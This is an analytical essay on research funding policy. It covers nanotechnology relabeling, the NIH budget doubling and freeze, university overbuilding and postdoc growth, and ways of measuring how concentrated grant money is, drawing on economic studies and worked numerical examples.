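Ireland began funding nanotechnology in 2001. Battard (2014), in *Policy Makers' Influence on the Emergence of a New Scientific Discipline*, compared six Irish research teams whose work was close enough to the field that they could call it nanotechnology. He tracked the use of "nano" in their publications and checked it against what team members said in interviews.

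Two of the teams changed how they worked, setting up in new laboratories where people from different disciplines shared equipment and projects. A third team, of computational physicists, joined a nanotechnology center, and a fourth, which studied semiconductors, used the word increasingly in its papers. Battard saw no change in the direction of either team's research. The last two teams worked on layers and surfaces of nanometer dimensions but barely used the word. One leader told him, "I don't care if people do not think I am a nanotechnologist."

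Six teams are too few to estimate how often each response occurs. But two of them refused the label, so counting the researchers who use it would miss some who do the work. It would also include some who have changed nothing about their research.

### Whether relabeling wastes the money

The argument against relabeling is that the funder sets aside money for new work and gets existing work, possibly at a higher price. If the premium in targeted NIH grants compensates scientists for changing research direction, as Myers thinks, a scientist who relabels her project collects the premium without making the change. Her project may also displace one from a scientist who would have changed direction.

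Bad labels also mislead the people who set budgets, whether scientists or agencies applied them. A legislator who read that agencies were spending $37.7 million on the risks of nanotechnology could reasonably have thought this was enough, not knowing that part of it was going to water filters.

Relabeling can be defended on the grounds that a shared label brings together people who would otherwise not meet. The toxicologists are the best example. They had spent years learning how tiny particles get from the lungs into the blood, which the new industry needed to know. If funders had excluded them for having done the work before, someone would have had to learn much of it again. Relabeling can also keep a useful line of research going after its old funder loses interest, as the German group tried to do with ultrafine particles.

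It is less clear how much the label itself connected researchers. Jones sees no evidence that the fields grouped under nanotechnology merged or are likely to, although he thinks the experience changed them. In Ireland, the teams that worked across disciplines had new laboratories and common equipment, while the semiconductor team adopted the word and carried on as before. This suggests that the benefit comes mostly from what researchers are paid to share. A funder that wants connections can pay for them directly, through joint projects or instruments, without having to tolerate relabeling.

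Relabeling is probably less wasteful than it looks when the work is good enough to have deserved support from the ordinary budget. The label then mainly changes which budget funds the work, and leaves more of the ordinary budget for other projects. The loss is greatest when the funder urgently needs something that nobody is doing, because even an excellent project on an old question doesn't meet that need.

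### Detecting relabeling in text

Funders could look for relabeling by comparing a scientist's proposal with the papers she wrote before the program existed. Myers's similarity score would serve as a starting point, but it treats a fashionable word like any other. The comparison should separate the label from the rest of the text and measure two things:

label shift = (label words per 1,000 words in the proposal) − (label words per 1,000 words in earlier papers)

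continuity = similarity(proposal, earlier papers), after deleting the label words from both

The colloid chemist's label words would include "nanoparticle" and "nanoscale," and the rest of the text would describe her materials, instruments and measurements. When the label shift is large, high continuity with her earlier work means she has probably kept the project and changed its name, while low continuity makes redirection more likely. A project may be misreported if an agency lists it under nanotechnology safety but its proposal hardly mentions toxicity or exposure.

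Neither number means much without a comparison, because proposals differ from papers in style and every scientist's work drifts a little over time. A field's vocabulary can also change for everyone, including people who never apply for the new money. To know how much change is normal, the analyst would need ordinary proposals by the same scientist, or papers by similar colleagues who did not apply. Simple word searches also produce false matches. A search for any word containing "nano" will find "nanosecond" and even NaNO3, the formula for sodium nitrate.

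An applicant can defeat the method by proposing work she doesn't intend to do. If the chemist adds two pages on drug delivery, for example, her proposal will look like redirection. Her later papers would help to expose this, since they would resemble her old papers more than the proposal, but the same would be true if she had tried the new project and it had failed. Her budget request is another clue, because a chemist who plans to work with living cells will need equipment to grow them.

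A reader cannot tell from text alone whether scientists are relabeling their work or honestly recognizing that it fits the category, since in both cases the work stays the same and the words change. To check, the funder could give experts a sample of proposals with the label removed and ask which ones fit the definition. Dates also help, since the American initiative cannot be the reason a scientist was already calling her particles "nano" in 1995.

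Funders are in the best position to run this test, because they often publish short descriptions of winning projects but seldom release losing proposals. An outside researcher who has only the winners will miss the relabeling that reviewers recognized.

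## The NIH budget doubling and the cost of rapid growth

When Congress doubled the NIH budget, scientists had little reason to relabel their work, because the new money was open to almost any medical research. They responded by applying for more grants and running bigger laboratories. Then the growth stopped, and within three years an applicant's chance of winning a standard grant was about a third lower than before the doubling began. There is good evidence that this hurt many scientists, though the evidence for harm to science as a whole is much weaker.

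### From 15 percent growth to none

NIH's budget went from about $14 billion to $27 billion in five years. Adjusted for the price of biomedical research, which rises faster than consumer prices, the increase was 66 percent. The Bush administration then recommended a sharp slowdown in growth, and Congress largely agreed. The budget grew by 3 percent in 2004 and 2.2 percent in 2005, shrank by 0.1 percent in 2006 and stayed level in 2007. Because costs kept rising, the budget had lost 10.9 percent of its real value by 2007, Freeman and Van Reenen report. NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, said that people had not expected the budget to fall behind inflation even in the worst case.

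According to Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, NIH's budget grew by 66 percent in real terms and then fell by 10.9 percent. That left it about 48 percent larger than at the start, with nearly three-quarters of the gain intact, so their statement that the decline undid much of the increase seems too strong. But laboratories had expanded to use the entire increase. NIH's in-house laboratories, which employ thousands of researchers, lost 9 percent of their principal investigators.

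### Why success rates fell after the budget had doubled

These are Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for R01 and equivalent grants:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| Applications from first-time applicants | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
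| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Their success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |

(Their main table gives 21.3 percent for first-time applicants in 1998, but that is the 1997 rate. The 22.7 percent comes from their year-by-year appendix.)

These grants did not become easier to win even during the doubling. Between 1998 and 2003 the number of awards grew by 18 percent and the number of applications by 21 percent. NIH spent much of the new money on larger grants, and the average new R01 rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003. In the next three years awards fell by 19 percent while applications rose by another 18 percent. NIH made fewer of these awards in 2006 than in 1998, although its budget was about twice as large.

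New awards can fall sharply without a budget cut because each grant commits the agency's money for several years. Suppose an agency can afford 400 grants at a time and each lasts four years. In a normal year, 100 grants end and the agency makes 100 new ones. If its budget grows by 15 percent, it can afford 460 grants, so it makes 160 new awards that year. The next year only 100 old grants end, so if the budget stays level, new awards drop back to 100. Something like this probably happened at NIH. The total number of research grants it funded stayed between 46,000 and 48,000 from 2003 to 2006, even as new grants became much harder to get.

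It is less obvious why scientists applied more when their chances were getting worse. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a small model. A scientist wants one grant, which is worth *V* to her. Each application costs her *c* in time and trouble and has a probability *p* of winning. A second application helps only if it wins and the other one loses, so it is worth writing when

*p* × (1 − *p*) × *V* > *c*

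Suppose the effort of applying for a grant is equivalent to 10 percent of the grant's value. A top scientist with a 90 percent chance of success would gain only 9 percent of the grant's value from a second application, which is less than the effort it takes, so she sends one. If her chance falls to 60 percent, a second application adds 24 percent, so she sends two. Cutting the number of awards can therefore increase the number of applications, at least until enough discouraged scientists stop applying.

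The records on resubmission fit this account. The share of original proposals for new R01s that won funding fell from 17 percent in 2003 to 7.9 percent in 2006. The average number of submissions per new award rose from 1.7 in 2003 to 2.1 in 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that revising and resubmitting could delay a project by perhaps a year. Scientists who write more proposals also have less time to review other people's, just when there are more to review.

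The number of previously funded scientists who applied each year also rose, by 17 percent between 2003 and 2006. Their applications rose by 21 percent, so most of the increase came from more people applying, not from each person sending more applications within the year. Some of the additional applicants were probably new competitors whose careers the doubling had helped. Others would not have needed to apply if they had won a grant the year before. The yearly totals don't separate the two groups.

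Success rates also fell at the National Science Foundation, which had no comparable surge. Between 1997 and 2006 it raised its average award by 72 percent and the number of awards by only 13 percent, hoping that scientists with larger grants would write fewer proposals. Instead, proposals rose from about 20,000 to 31,500 a year, and the share that won funding fell from 30 to 21 percent. NIH might therefore have had some of the same trouble if its budget had grown more slowly but it had still put so much of the money into larger grants.

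### The cost of growing quickly

Freeman and Van Reenen's diagnosis borrows a model that economists use for investment in factories and machines. When demand rises, firms build quickly, and when they have enough capacity they cut back sharply, so investment swings much more than demand does. In the version for research, the capacity is people:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t−1)

K(t) is the number of researchers in year *t*, I(t) is the number of newly trained researchers who enter that year, and δ is the share who leave each year. Freeman and Van Reenen add an adjustment cost that rises faster than the change in size. They think that building five new laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one.

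Imagine a field of 100 researchers in which 5 percent leave each year, so that five entrants a year keep it at the same size. A funder wants 120 researchers. It could add 10 a year for two years or 2 a year for ten years. In the first year of the faster plan, 95 of the original researchers remain, so the field needs 15 entrants to reach 110. In the second year 104.5 remain, and it needs 15.5 entrants to reach 120. After that it only has to replace the 6 who leave each year. If the adjustment cost equals the square of each year's growth, the two plans compare as follows:

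| | Two-year plan | Ten-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers added per year | 10 | 2 |
| Entrants per year during growth | 15, then 15.5 | 7, rising to 7.9 |
| Entrants per year afterward | 6 | 6 |
| Total adjustment cost | 10² + 10² = 200 | 10 × 2² = 40 |

The two-year plan costs five times as much and produces a field of the same size. It is also hard on newcomers, because openings triple and then fall by about 60 percent, even though the field never shrinks. A student who starts a doctorate when there are 15 openings a year may finish when there are 6. Postdocs who joined laboratories during the NIH doubling were in roughly this position.

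The fivefold difference depends on squaring the growth. If the cost rose in proportion to growth, each plan would cost 20. Freeman and Van Reenen cite studies that found large adjustment costs in research and development, but they assume the shape of the curve rather than estimating it for NIH. They acknowledge in a note that a sudden jump would be better than a gradual rise if the main cost were fixed and unrecoverable, though they think this unlikely for research as a whole.

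The calculation also leaves out the work that the extra researchers do in the meantime. Over ten years, the two-year plan provides 1,190 researcher-years and the ten-year plan 1,110. The faster plan therefore provides 80 more researcher-years, but its adjustment costs are 160 units higher. It is worthwhile if each extra researcher-year is worth at least two units more than it costs to fund. Freeman and Van Reenen ignore any benefit from getting results early, apart from ordinary discounting. This is reasonable for medical research in general, but less so for a funder trying to stop an epidemic.

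### Whether the money bought more or better science

Nobody can observe what American biomedicine would have produced without the doubling, so every study must use another comparison. The crudest is with the earlier trend. The physiologist Sachs, in *Is the NIH budget saturated?*, concluded that the extra funds "left no clear scientific record." The number of biomedical papers published by American laboratories rose steadily after 1999, with no jump to match the budget. The share of American scientific papers in biology and medicine did not rise between 1995 and 2005, although these fields were getting a growing share of the nation's basic research money.

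These totals are weak evidence. They count a minor paper and a major discovery equally, and a laboratory that opened in 2002 might not have published its best work by 2005. Still, they make it hard to argue that output rose nearly as fast as spending.

Freeman and Van Reenen describe a study in which Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who barely won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who barely missed one. Small differences in score near the cutoff are largely luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Winning a grant had only a small effect on research output, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. In later work, summarized in Sampat's *Taking Stock*, Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship increased publications and the likelihood of remaining an active researcher.

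The comparison of near-winners and near-losers measures the effect of a single grant on a borderline applicant. If many near-losers revise their proposals and win a year later, or find another funder, the grant will appear to have had little effect even if the money was essential to the work. The study also covers mostly the years before the doubling, and its results don't show how fast a budget should grow.

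Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, came closer to studying the doubling itself. He studied scientists who won their first R01 either between 1995 and 1997, before the budget rose, or between 2001 and 2003. He matched each winner with an average of two scientists who had similar publication records and institutions but no R01 yet, 14,547 people in all, and compared their papers over the following five years. He measured novelty as the proportion of subject keywords in a scientist's papers that appeared in combinations new to PubMed, giving more weight to papers in influential journals.

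He found that, relative to the matched scientists, R01 winners had 14 percent fewer papers after the doubling than before it, 16 percent fewer citations and 9 percent less novelty. The winners' lead shrank, but these figures don't show that their total output fell. In his simplest model, winners published 2.6 times as much as their matches before the doubling and 2.3 times as much after it.

He reports that winners published, on average, about 18 papers in five years before the doubling and about 19 after it, with no change in citations per paper. Non-winners went from about 5 papers to about 6, and their papers drew more citations than before. Novelty was the only measure that declined among winners, and it declined somewhat among non-winners too.

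Lerchenmueller would say that output was rising generally and the winners failed to keep up. But the non-winners all had other NIH support, such as fellowships and small grants. The doubling may have helped them too, which could have shrunk the winners' lead. The five years after a grant in 2001–03 also overlapped with the freeze, when scientists had to spend more of their time on proposals.

He attributes the decline to scientists choosing safer projects when they face less competition for money. As evidence, he found that the decline was 1.7 to 3 times as large among the top fifth of scientists as among the rest, which would be surprising if NIH had simply been funding worse applicants. But competition barely eased for the people he studied. Freeman and Van Reenen's yearly figures imply that the average success rate for first-time applicants rose from 19.4 percent in 1995–97 to 21.1 percent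 in 2001–03. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect the opposite, that scientists become cautious when money is scarce and choose manageable topics that reviewers already like.

The 2009 economic stimulus provides evidence on a narrower question, whether NIH runs out of good projects when it gets more money. NIH had two years to spend its share, and it used some of the money to fund applications that reviewers had rated highly but that had fallen just below the payline, the worst score that still gets funding. NIH counted 3,869 such awards in 2009, worth $1.41 billion. The applicants had written their proposals before they knew about the stimulus, so they could not have tailored them to it.

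Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 of these stimulus projects with 9,866 that NIH funded from its regular budget under the same announcements. The stimulus projects' most cited papers received 13.8 percent fewer citations per dollar of project cost. The stimulus projects were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but no more likely to publish nothing. They produced about 9 percent fewer papers per dollar, though that difference was statistically weak.

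Most of the gap was among R01s, and it nearly disappeared when Park and colleagues accounted for visible traits such as team size. These results measure the quality of the next projects in line, not how a surge affects the researchers who carry them out. They suggest that NIH could fund well past its usual cutoff and get research only modestly less influential. If the doubling did disappoint, a shortage of good proposals was probably not the main reason.

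The most encouraging estimate comes from *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019), which estimated that an extra $10 million for a research area led private companies to take out 2.7 more patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This figure is net of private research that the public money displaced. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. The estimate is based on funding windfalls between 1980 and 2012. In some years, more of a research area's borderline proposals happened to land above NIH's payline, so the area received extra money for reasons that had little to do with its promise.

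A study that considered only the funded disease would thus miss half the benefit, which is one reason to distrust quick verdicts on the doubling. But the estimate applies to a small funding increase in one area while funding for neighboring areas stays roughly the same. In a surge, all areas grow at once and compete to hire the same people. Scaling up the 2.7-patent estimate to the billions that the doubling added could therefore overstate what it achieved.

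Sampat also describes a 2025 study of the grants that NIH would not have made if its budget had been 40 percent smaller. Among drugs approved between 2000 and 2023, 51.4 percent had a patent that cited research from at least one such grant. A citation does not prove that the drug depended on the research, but with a share this large, the lower-ranked grants probably had some value.

### Whether the doubling harmed science

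The economist Jaffe, who favors more money for science, wrote in *Double research funding?* that the surge "has hurt, not helped, US life scientists." Jaffe argued that laboratories expanded beyond what a level budget could support. When growth of about 15 percent a year ended, as it had to, they were stuck with people and projects they could not pay for. On this argument, the resulting losses were greater than the value of the extra research, so Congress would have done better to raise the budget slowly, or perhaps not to double it at all.

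The number of active NIH research grants rose by 37 percent between 1998 and 2003. *Doubling Down* (2023), a commentary on a proposal to double the budget again, says the first doubling brought rapid growth at medical centers and pressure to spend the money quickly. But the crowding began before the doubling. The number of previously funded scientists applying for R01s had been growing by 3.3 percent a year since 1980, and it grew by 3.8 percent a year from 1998 to 2006. The trend changed more among first-time applicants, whose numbers fell by more than a fifth between 1980 and 1998 and then rose by a third by 2006.

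The growth also had to end. At the same pace, the budget would have passed $50 billion in 2008 and $100 billion in 2013. But Congress could have slowed it gradually, and many defenders of the doubling blame the freeze for everything that went wrong. Funding gaps do cause damage of their own. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax and earnings records to study delays in NIH grants. In laboratories that depended on a single R01, an interruption of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member would stop working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a relative increase of 40 percent.

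In the example of the field with 120 researchers, openings fall from 15.5 a year to 6 after the two-year plan, even if the funder never cuts anything. If the budget then loses 10.9 percent of its value over three years and the workforce shrinks with it, openings drop below two a year. As a rough estimate, the end of rapid growth causes about two-thirds of the total fall and the freeze causes the rest. After the ten-year plan, the same freeze would also leave fewer than two openings a year, but newcomers would have been expecting about 8 instead of more than 15. The defenders are right that a freeze is harmful however a field has grown, but a gentler end would not have spared the people who trained during the boom.

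The surge may even have helped cause the freeze, because a promise to double the budget lets politicians say they have finished once it doubles. This explanation is plausible, but one doubling is not enough to test it.

The claim that the losses were greater than the value of the research is the weakest part of the argument. The evidence for harm is mostly about careers, and young scientists can be treated badly even while their experiments produce a great deal of knowledge. None of the studies shows that the extra money reduced the total amount of good science. Lerchenmueller's study comes closest, but the winners he studied published as much as before.

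Freeman and Van Reenen make a more modest claim than Jaffe does. They argue that a gradual increase would have produced more science than the surge did. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of their argument published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2008, they say the data are consistent with this claim but admit that it is hard to determine whether it is true.

The obvious alternative is the ten-year doubling that the coalition in Congress had originally wanted. It would have required growth of about 7 percent a year and brought the budget to roughly the same level by 2008. But NIH would have received about $40 billion less between 1999 and 2007, so each dollar would have had to produce nearly a quarter more science to match the surge. This is possible if adjustment costs are as steep as Freeman and Van Reenen assume, but nobody has measured those costs well enough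 to know.

A slow increase also has to be renewed in many more annual budgets. In 2006 President Bush proposed doubling spending on basic research in the physical sciences at several agencies, including NSF, over the following decade. Congress authorized the increase but did not appropriate the money.

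## University hiring and building on temporary money

After 2003, scientists competed for fewer new grants while their universities kept expanding, often on borrowed money. Universities had hired people and planned laboratories because they expected NIH funding to keep growing, and many medical schools began construction only after the growth had stopped. The doubling encouraged this building, but universities had already been relying more and more on postdocs and grant-funded salaries for decades.

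### Why a university builds before it has the grants

The US government has paid for very little laboratory construction at universities since 1970. Bienenstock, Arvin and Korn explain the usual arrangement in *Have Universities Overbuilt Biomedical Research Facilities?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). The university pays for the building, often with a loan, and hires the scientists. If they win federal grants, the university recovers part of the construction cost through indirect cost payments, which depend on how much of the space is used for federally funded research. If they don't, the university bears the loss.

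*The Endless Frontier* (Stephan, 2015) compares the modern American university to a high-end shopping mall. Universities build attractive facilities and rent them to faculty, who pay with the indirect costs and salary money in their grants. New professors get a start-up package of equipment and staff, and after about three years they must fund their laboratories with outside money. In a 2003 survey, the packages for assistant professors of biology averaged about $403,000.

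A surge also looks bigger at the start than it is. The multi-year commitments that made new awards fall so sharply after 2003 also make them jump when a budget first rises. In *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012) calculated that if grants last four years and the budget has been level, a budget increase of X percent raises the money for new grants by 4X percent. The effect was weaker in 1999 because NIH's budget was already growing, but its spending on new grants still rose by 31 percent that year, while its spending on all research grants rose by 13 percent.

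Larson and colleagues call the likely reaction "early euphoria," in which department heads ask for more professors, students and buildings. By 2001 the money for new grants was growing by only 4 percent a year, although total grant spending was still rising by more than 10 percent. A dean who had planned a building around the 1999 figure would have been too optimistic even if Congress had never slowed the budget's growth.

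### A building financed on expected grants

Suppose a medical school borrows $55 million for 30 years at 5 percent interest to construct a building with 50 laboratories. It owes about $3.6 million a year. Each laboratory with a grant brings in $200,000 a year in indirect costs. Administration, electricity and upkeep take $120,000 of this, which leaves $80,000 for the debt.

| | While grants are plentiful | After success rates fall by a third |
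|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with a grant | 45 | 30 |
| Indirect costs received | $9.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Left for the debt | $3.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Debt payment | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
| Shortfall | None | $1.2 million a year |

The shortfall could reach $3 million if the school has to keep heating and staffing the 15 laboratories that lost their grants. The school may also have spent $20 million on start-up packages, which it cannot get back.

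This example assumes that the number of funded laboratories falls as fast as the success rate. That is too pessimistic for an established department, because the total number of NIH research grants stayed roughly level from 2003 to 2006. It is more realistic for a new building full of people who have yet to win their first grant. The example is also too optimistic in one respect, because a real school may have less left over for its debt after paying its other indirect costs. Nature's *Keeping the Lights On* (2014) reports that indirect costs took 31 cents of each NIH research dollar at Stanford, with about 15 cents going to administration and 7 to running the facilities.

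Harvard Medical School had this problem on a larger scale. According to The Harvard Crimson's *White Coats Face Red Balance Sheets at Harvard Medical School*, debt from the school's New Research Building strained its finances for 15 years. Jeffrey Flier, who became dean in 2007, said the school owed about $500 million early in his term, much of it for that building. Under Flier, the school paid off about $170 million, and he recommended selling either the building or an older one next door.

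### How much medical schools built

Research space in the biological, biomedical and health sciences grew by a third between 2001 and 2006, according to Stephan. The 84 medical schools that the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) surveyed in 2006 planned to keep building, adding 26 percent to their research space. *Med schools are building but the wells run dry* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2007) reported that the schools also expected their NIH grants to rise by 30 percent between 2003 and 2008. NIH's total budget grew by about 5 percent between 2003 and 2007, before adjusting for inflation.

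Schools could not all win a larger share of NIH's money, though any one of them could reasonably hope to. Shirley Tilghman, then president of Princeton, said of this hope that "it does not compute." The University of Pennsylvania was then building a $370 million research tower, and a senior official in its medical school admitted that two floors might have to stay unfinished if NIH funding didn't recover.

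*Sustaining the Engine of U.S. Biomedical Discovery* (Heinig, Krakower and colleagues, 2007) described medical centers that had expanded during the doubling and then faced shortfalls. Stephan cites an AAMC survey from the article that put medical schools' average debt payments on buildings at $3.5 million in 2003 and $6.9 million in 2008. The 2008 figure was presumably a projection, since the article came out in 2007.

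Researchers disagree about whether this was overbuilding. Bruce Alberts argued in a 2010 *Science* editorial, *Overbuilding Research Capacity*, that NIH's payments for salaries and overhead encouraged institutions to expand indefinitely. Bienenstock and colleagues replied that there was no sign of excess space. Between 1987 and 1995, universities had just under 7,000 square feet of biomedical research space for every million dollars of NIH funding, adjusted for inflation. The figure fell to about 4,300 in 2003 and recovered only to 5,700 by 2011. They took the earlier level as normal and concluded that there was still a shortage.

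The same numbers look worse to someone with a loan to repay. They imply that each square foot was associated with about $233 of NIH money in 2003 and $175 in 2011, a drop of a quarter. Scientists could be short of space while universities were short of the income to pay for it. Bienenstock and colleagues also concede that some institutions may have overbuilt, which a national average would not reveal. (Two of the three held senior administrative posts at Stanford, which benefits from the reimbursement they were defending.)

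### Faculty who have to raise their own salaries

Universities can limit their risk by paying salaries from soft money, such as grants. By the end of the 1960s, NIH regularly paid part of the salaries of tenured professors, and almost half of all medical-school faculty received some federal salary support. Stephan writes that medical-school professors who don't treat patients, even tenured ones, now routinely get close to 100 percent of their pay from grants. Tenure at such a school may let professors keep their title without protecting their income.

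During the doubling, more faculty held positions of this kind, which Stephan considers one reason NIH grants became so much larger. If grants have to cover more of each professor's salary, the same NIH budget pays for fewer grants. Universities that moved salaries onto grants to protect themselves therefore made grants scarcer for everyone.

### More postdocs, mostly without a professorship to go to

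Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18 percent during the doubling, while the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13 percent. Many of the additional postdocs were born abroad, and about half of the foreign-born had earned their doctorates abroad. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20 to 30 percent of the larger group in the 2000s could expect a position in academic research.

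Universities also raised admissions to biomedical doctoral programs by 23 percent in five years, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015). The paper compares surveys of postdocs from 1995, 2001 and 2003 and finds that postdocs stayed longer in their positions after the budget rose. American citizens stayed longer but published no more than before. Publications did rise among permanent residents from other countries, whose stays did not lengthen.

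Hur and colleagues describe postdoc positions as both training and a place to wait for a better job. The results for citizens suggest that the new money paid for a good deal of waiting. But comparing different years can't separate the effects of the doubling from those of other changes in the job market.

### How more money led to more competition

*Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson, 2012) simulates these reactions on a computer using system dynamics, a method for studying how effects feed back on their own causes, often after a delay.

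Imagine 1,000 researchers who each send one application a year to an agency that makes 300 awards, so the success rate is 30 percent. The agency's budget grows until it can make 420 awards, and laboratories spend the money on students and postdocs. When the budget levels off, there are 1,400 applicants, and the success rate is still 30 percent. But the people who started training in the last years of growth have not applied yet. Once they do, 1,600 people compete for 420 awards, and the rate drops to 26 percent. Researchers respond by sending an average of 1.25 applications each, so the agency receives 2,000 applications and funds 21 percent of them.

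The last step only uses up time, since the agency still makes 420 awards. Robert Siliciano, an infectious disease expert at Johns Hopkins, told a Senate panel in 2007 that the share of his time spent on applications had risen from about 30 percent to about 60 percent.

The simulation adds pressure from employers. When NIH has more money, universities build and hire, then expect their faculty to win enough grants to justify the expense. Low success rates also make research less attractive in the simulation, so some young people leave, which should limit the growth. But laboratories can replace them. Gomez Diaz and colleagues quote Michael Teitelbaum, who studies the scientific workforce, as saying that more students and postdocs "can be readily recruited" from countries with fewer opportunities. He thought this had happened during the doubling.

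The model, calibrated to American data from 1970 to 2012, reproduces the general rise in applications and fall in success rates but gets some of the timing wrong. Real applications increased moderately at first and then steeply, a pattern the simulation misses.

In a simulation without the doubling, the budget grew by about 8 percent a year and overtook the budget with the doubling soon after 2009. Success rates stayed higher for most of the period. There were fewer researchers, but they spent less time on applications, so total hours of research were about the same. If this is right, the doubling added almost no research time.

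That result depends heavily on how the model treats Congress. In the model, the doubling uses up a stock of "political support", so growth stops afterward, but Congress keeps raising the budget if there is no doubling. Political support has no real unit of measurement, and nobody can check whether Congress would have been so steady. The model also counts hours, which leaves out any benefit from better equipment. Its account of how hiring led to competition is much more believable than its estimate of what the doubling achieved.

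### What the doubling caused and what was already happening

The ratio of postdocs to tenured professors in the life sciences had already risen by half between 1987 and 1999, and Freeman and Van Reenen say it changed little during the doubling. An increase of 18 percent over five years is about 3.4 percent a year. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, calculate that the number of postdocs in all fields grew by an average of 3.2 percent a year, from 18,101 in 1979 to a peak of 68,500 in 2019. The two rates cover different fields, and the counting has improved, but growth during the doubling was not unusually fast.

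The shortage of professorships is also older. *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* reports that full-time faculty positions in the biological sciences fell between 1981 and 2006, while postdoc numbers rose. (Freeman and Van Reenen's 13 percent increase covers senior faculty in the broader life sciences over a shorter period.) In 1976 a committee of the National Research Council advised slower growth in the biomedical workforce. Another, led by Tilghman in the late 1990s, called for restraint in graduate admissions, but universities largely ignored it. Laboratories depend on low-paid trainees, so they have reason to keep recruiting them whether or not there will be jobs for them later.

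Universities had been through a similar boom before. Federal support for their research nearly quadrupled in real terms between 1958 and 1968, and the number of doctorates awarded each year tripled during the 1960s. Administrators who helped write an influential 1960 report admitted that a federal retreat would leave universities in a difficult position, but dismissed the possibility. Federal support then grew by only 5 percent between 1968 and 1978.

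The building boom, the rise in doctoral admissions and the recruitment of postdocs from abroad are the changes that best fit the timing of the doubling. Ginther and Rosenbloom find that there were as many temporary visa holders as American citizens among postdocs in 1994, and that the two numbers began to diverge in 1999. They attribute the increase in visa holders, and a later increase in citizens, largely to the doubling.

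The doubling of the NIH budget probably affected competition for grants well beyond 2003, though other causes contributed. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* reports that about 60,000 people applied for NIH research project grants in the five years ending in 2003, and nearly 90,000 in the five years ending in 2015. About 27,500 applicants won grants in each period.

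### Hiring and admissions in 2025 and 2026

Universities have recently had to plan for a steep drop in funding instead of a boom. The Trump administration proposed cutting NIH's budget from about $48 billion in 2025 to about $27 billion in 2026, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). In the medical school example, NIH's 15 percent cap on indirect costs would also have reduced the school's indirect cost payments from $200,000 to $60,000 per funded laboratory, enough to cover half the cost of running the laboratory and none of the debt.

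Many universities cut back before they knew whether any of this would happen. Stanford froze staff hiring in February 2025, and Harvard paused faculty and staff hiring in March. UMass Chan Medical School withdrew its offers to biomedical doctoral students for that autumn. In May, Columbia dismissed or declined to renew nearly 180 people whose work depended at least partly on grants the government had terminated. These universities had other financial worries too, so not every cut was due to NIH alone.

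Total funding did not collapse as feared, because Congress kept NIH's budget roughly level and the courts blocked the cap. NIH awarded $36.94 billion to researchers across the country in fiscal 2024, according to AAU, an association of research universities, and AAMC's *How NIH Investment Fuels the American Economy* puts NIH's grants in 2025 at $36.58 billion, about 1 percent less. But the nearly level total did not help people whose grants the government canceled, and students who lost a place in 2025 may not have waited for another.

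Ginther and Rosenbloom think the United States may have reached "peak postdoc" for the foreseeable future, because of lower federal funding and likely limits on immigration. The number of postdocs who are American citizens has been falling since 2019, so universities would struggle to replace foreign recruits. Universities with more postdocs produce more research, so Ginther and Rosenbloom expect research output to fall if postdoc numbers do. Some of that correlation may exist because strong universities attract more postdocs. It is also hard to predict from NIH's budget how far postdoc numbers might fall, since they and biomedical funding stopped moving together after 2010.

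## How surge money is shared among researchers and institutions

The laboratories universities built around the time of the NIH doubling had to compete for money that was already very unevenly divided. During the doubling, the best-funded 1 percent of NIH investigators and the less-funded half both increased their share of project grants, while the share of those in between shrank. The evidence that rapid growth concentrates money is therefore mixed. The evidence is better that winning one grant helps a scientist win the next, though the size of the advantage varies widely between funders.

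### Two ways to measure concentration

Funding is concentrated when a few researchers or institutions hold a large part of it. The simplest measure is a top share, the percentage of the money that goes to the best-funded 1 or 10 percent. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how everyone else divides the rest. The Gini coefficient takes account of everyone:

Gini = (sum of the funding gaps between every pair of laboratories) / (number of laboratories × total funding)

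It is 0 when all laboratories receive the same amount and close to 1 when one laboratory out of many receives everything.

Suppose ten laboratories share $10 million, and a surge then doubles the total:

| | Before the surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Five small laboratories | $0.4 million each | $1 million each |
| Four medium laboratories | $1.5 million each | $2.5 million each |
| One large laboratory | $2 million | $5 million |
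| Share of the top 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Share of the bottom half | 20% | 25% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Before the surge, the gaps between all the pairs add up to $32 million, and dividing by 10 × $10 million gives a Gini of 0.32. Afterward they add up to $60 million, and dividing by 10 × $20 million gives 0.30. Funding became more concentrated by the top share but slightly less concentrated by the Gini, because the medium laboratories' share of the money fell while the shares of the large one and the small ones rose.

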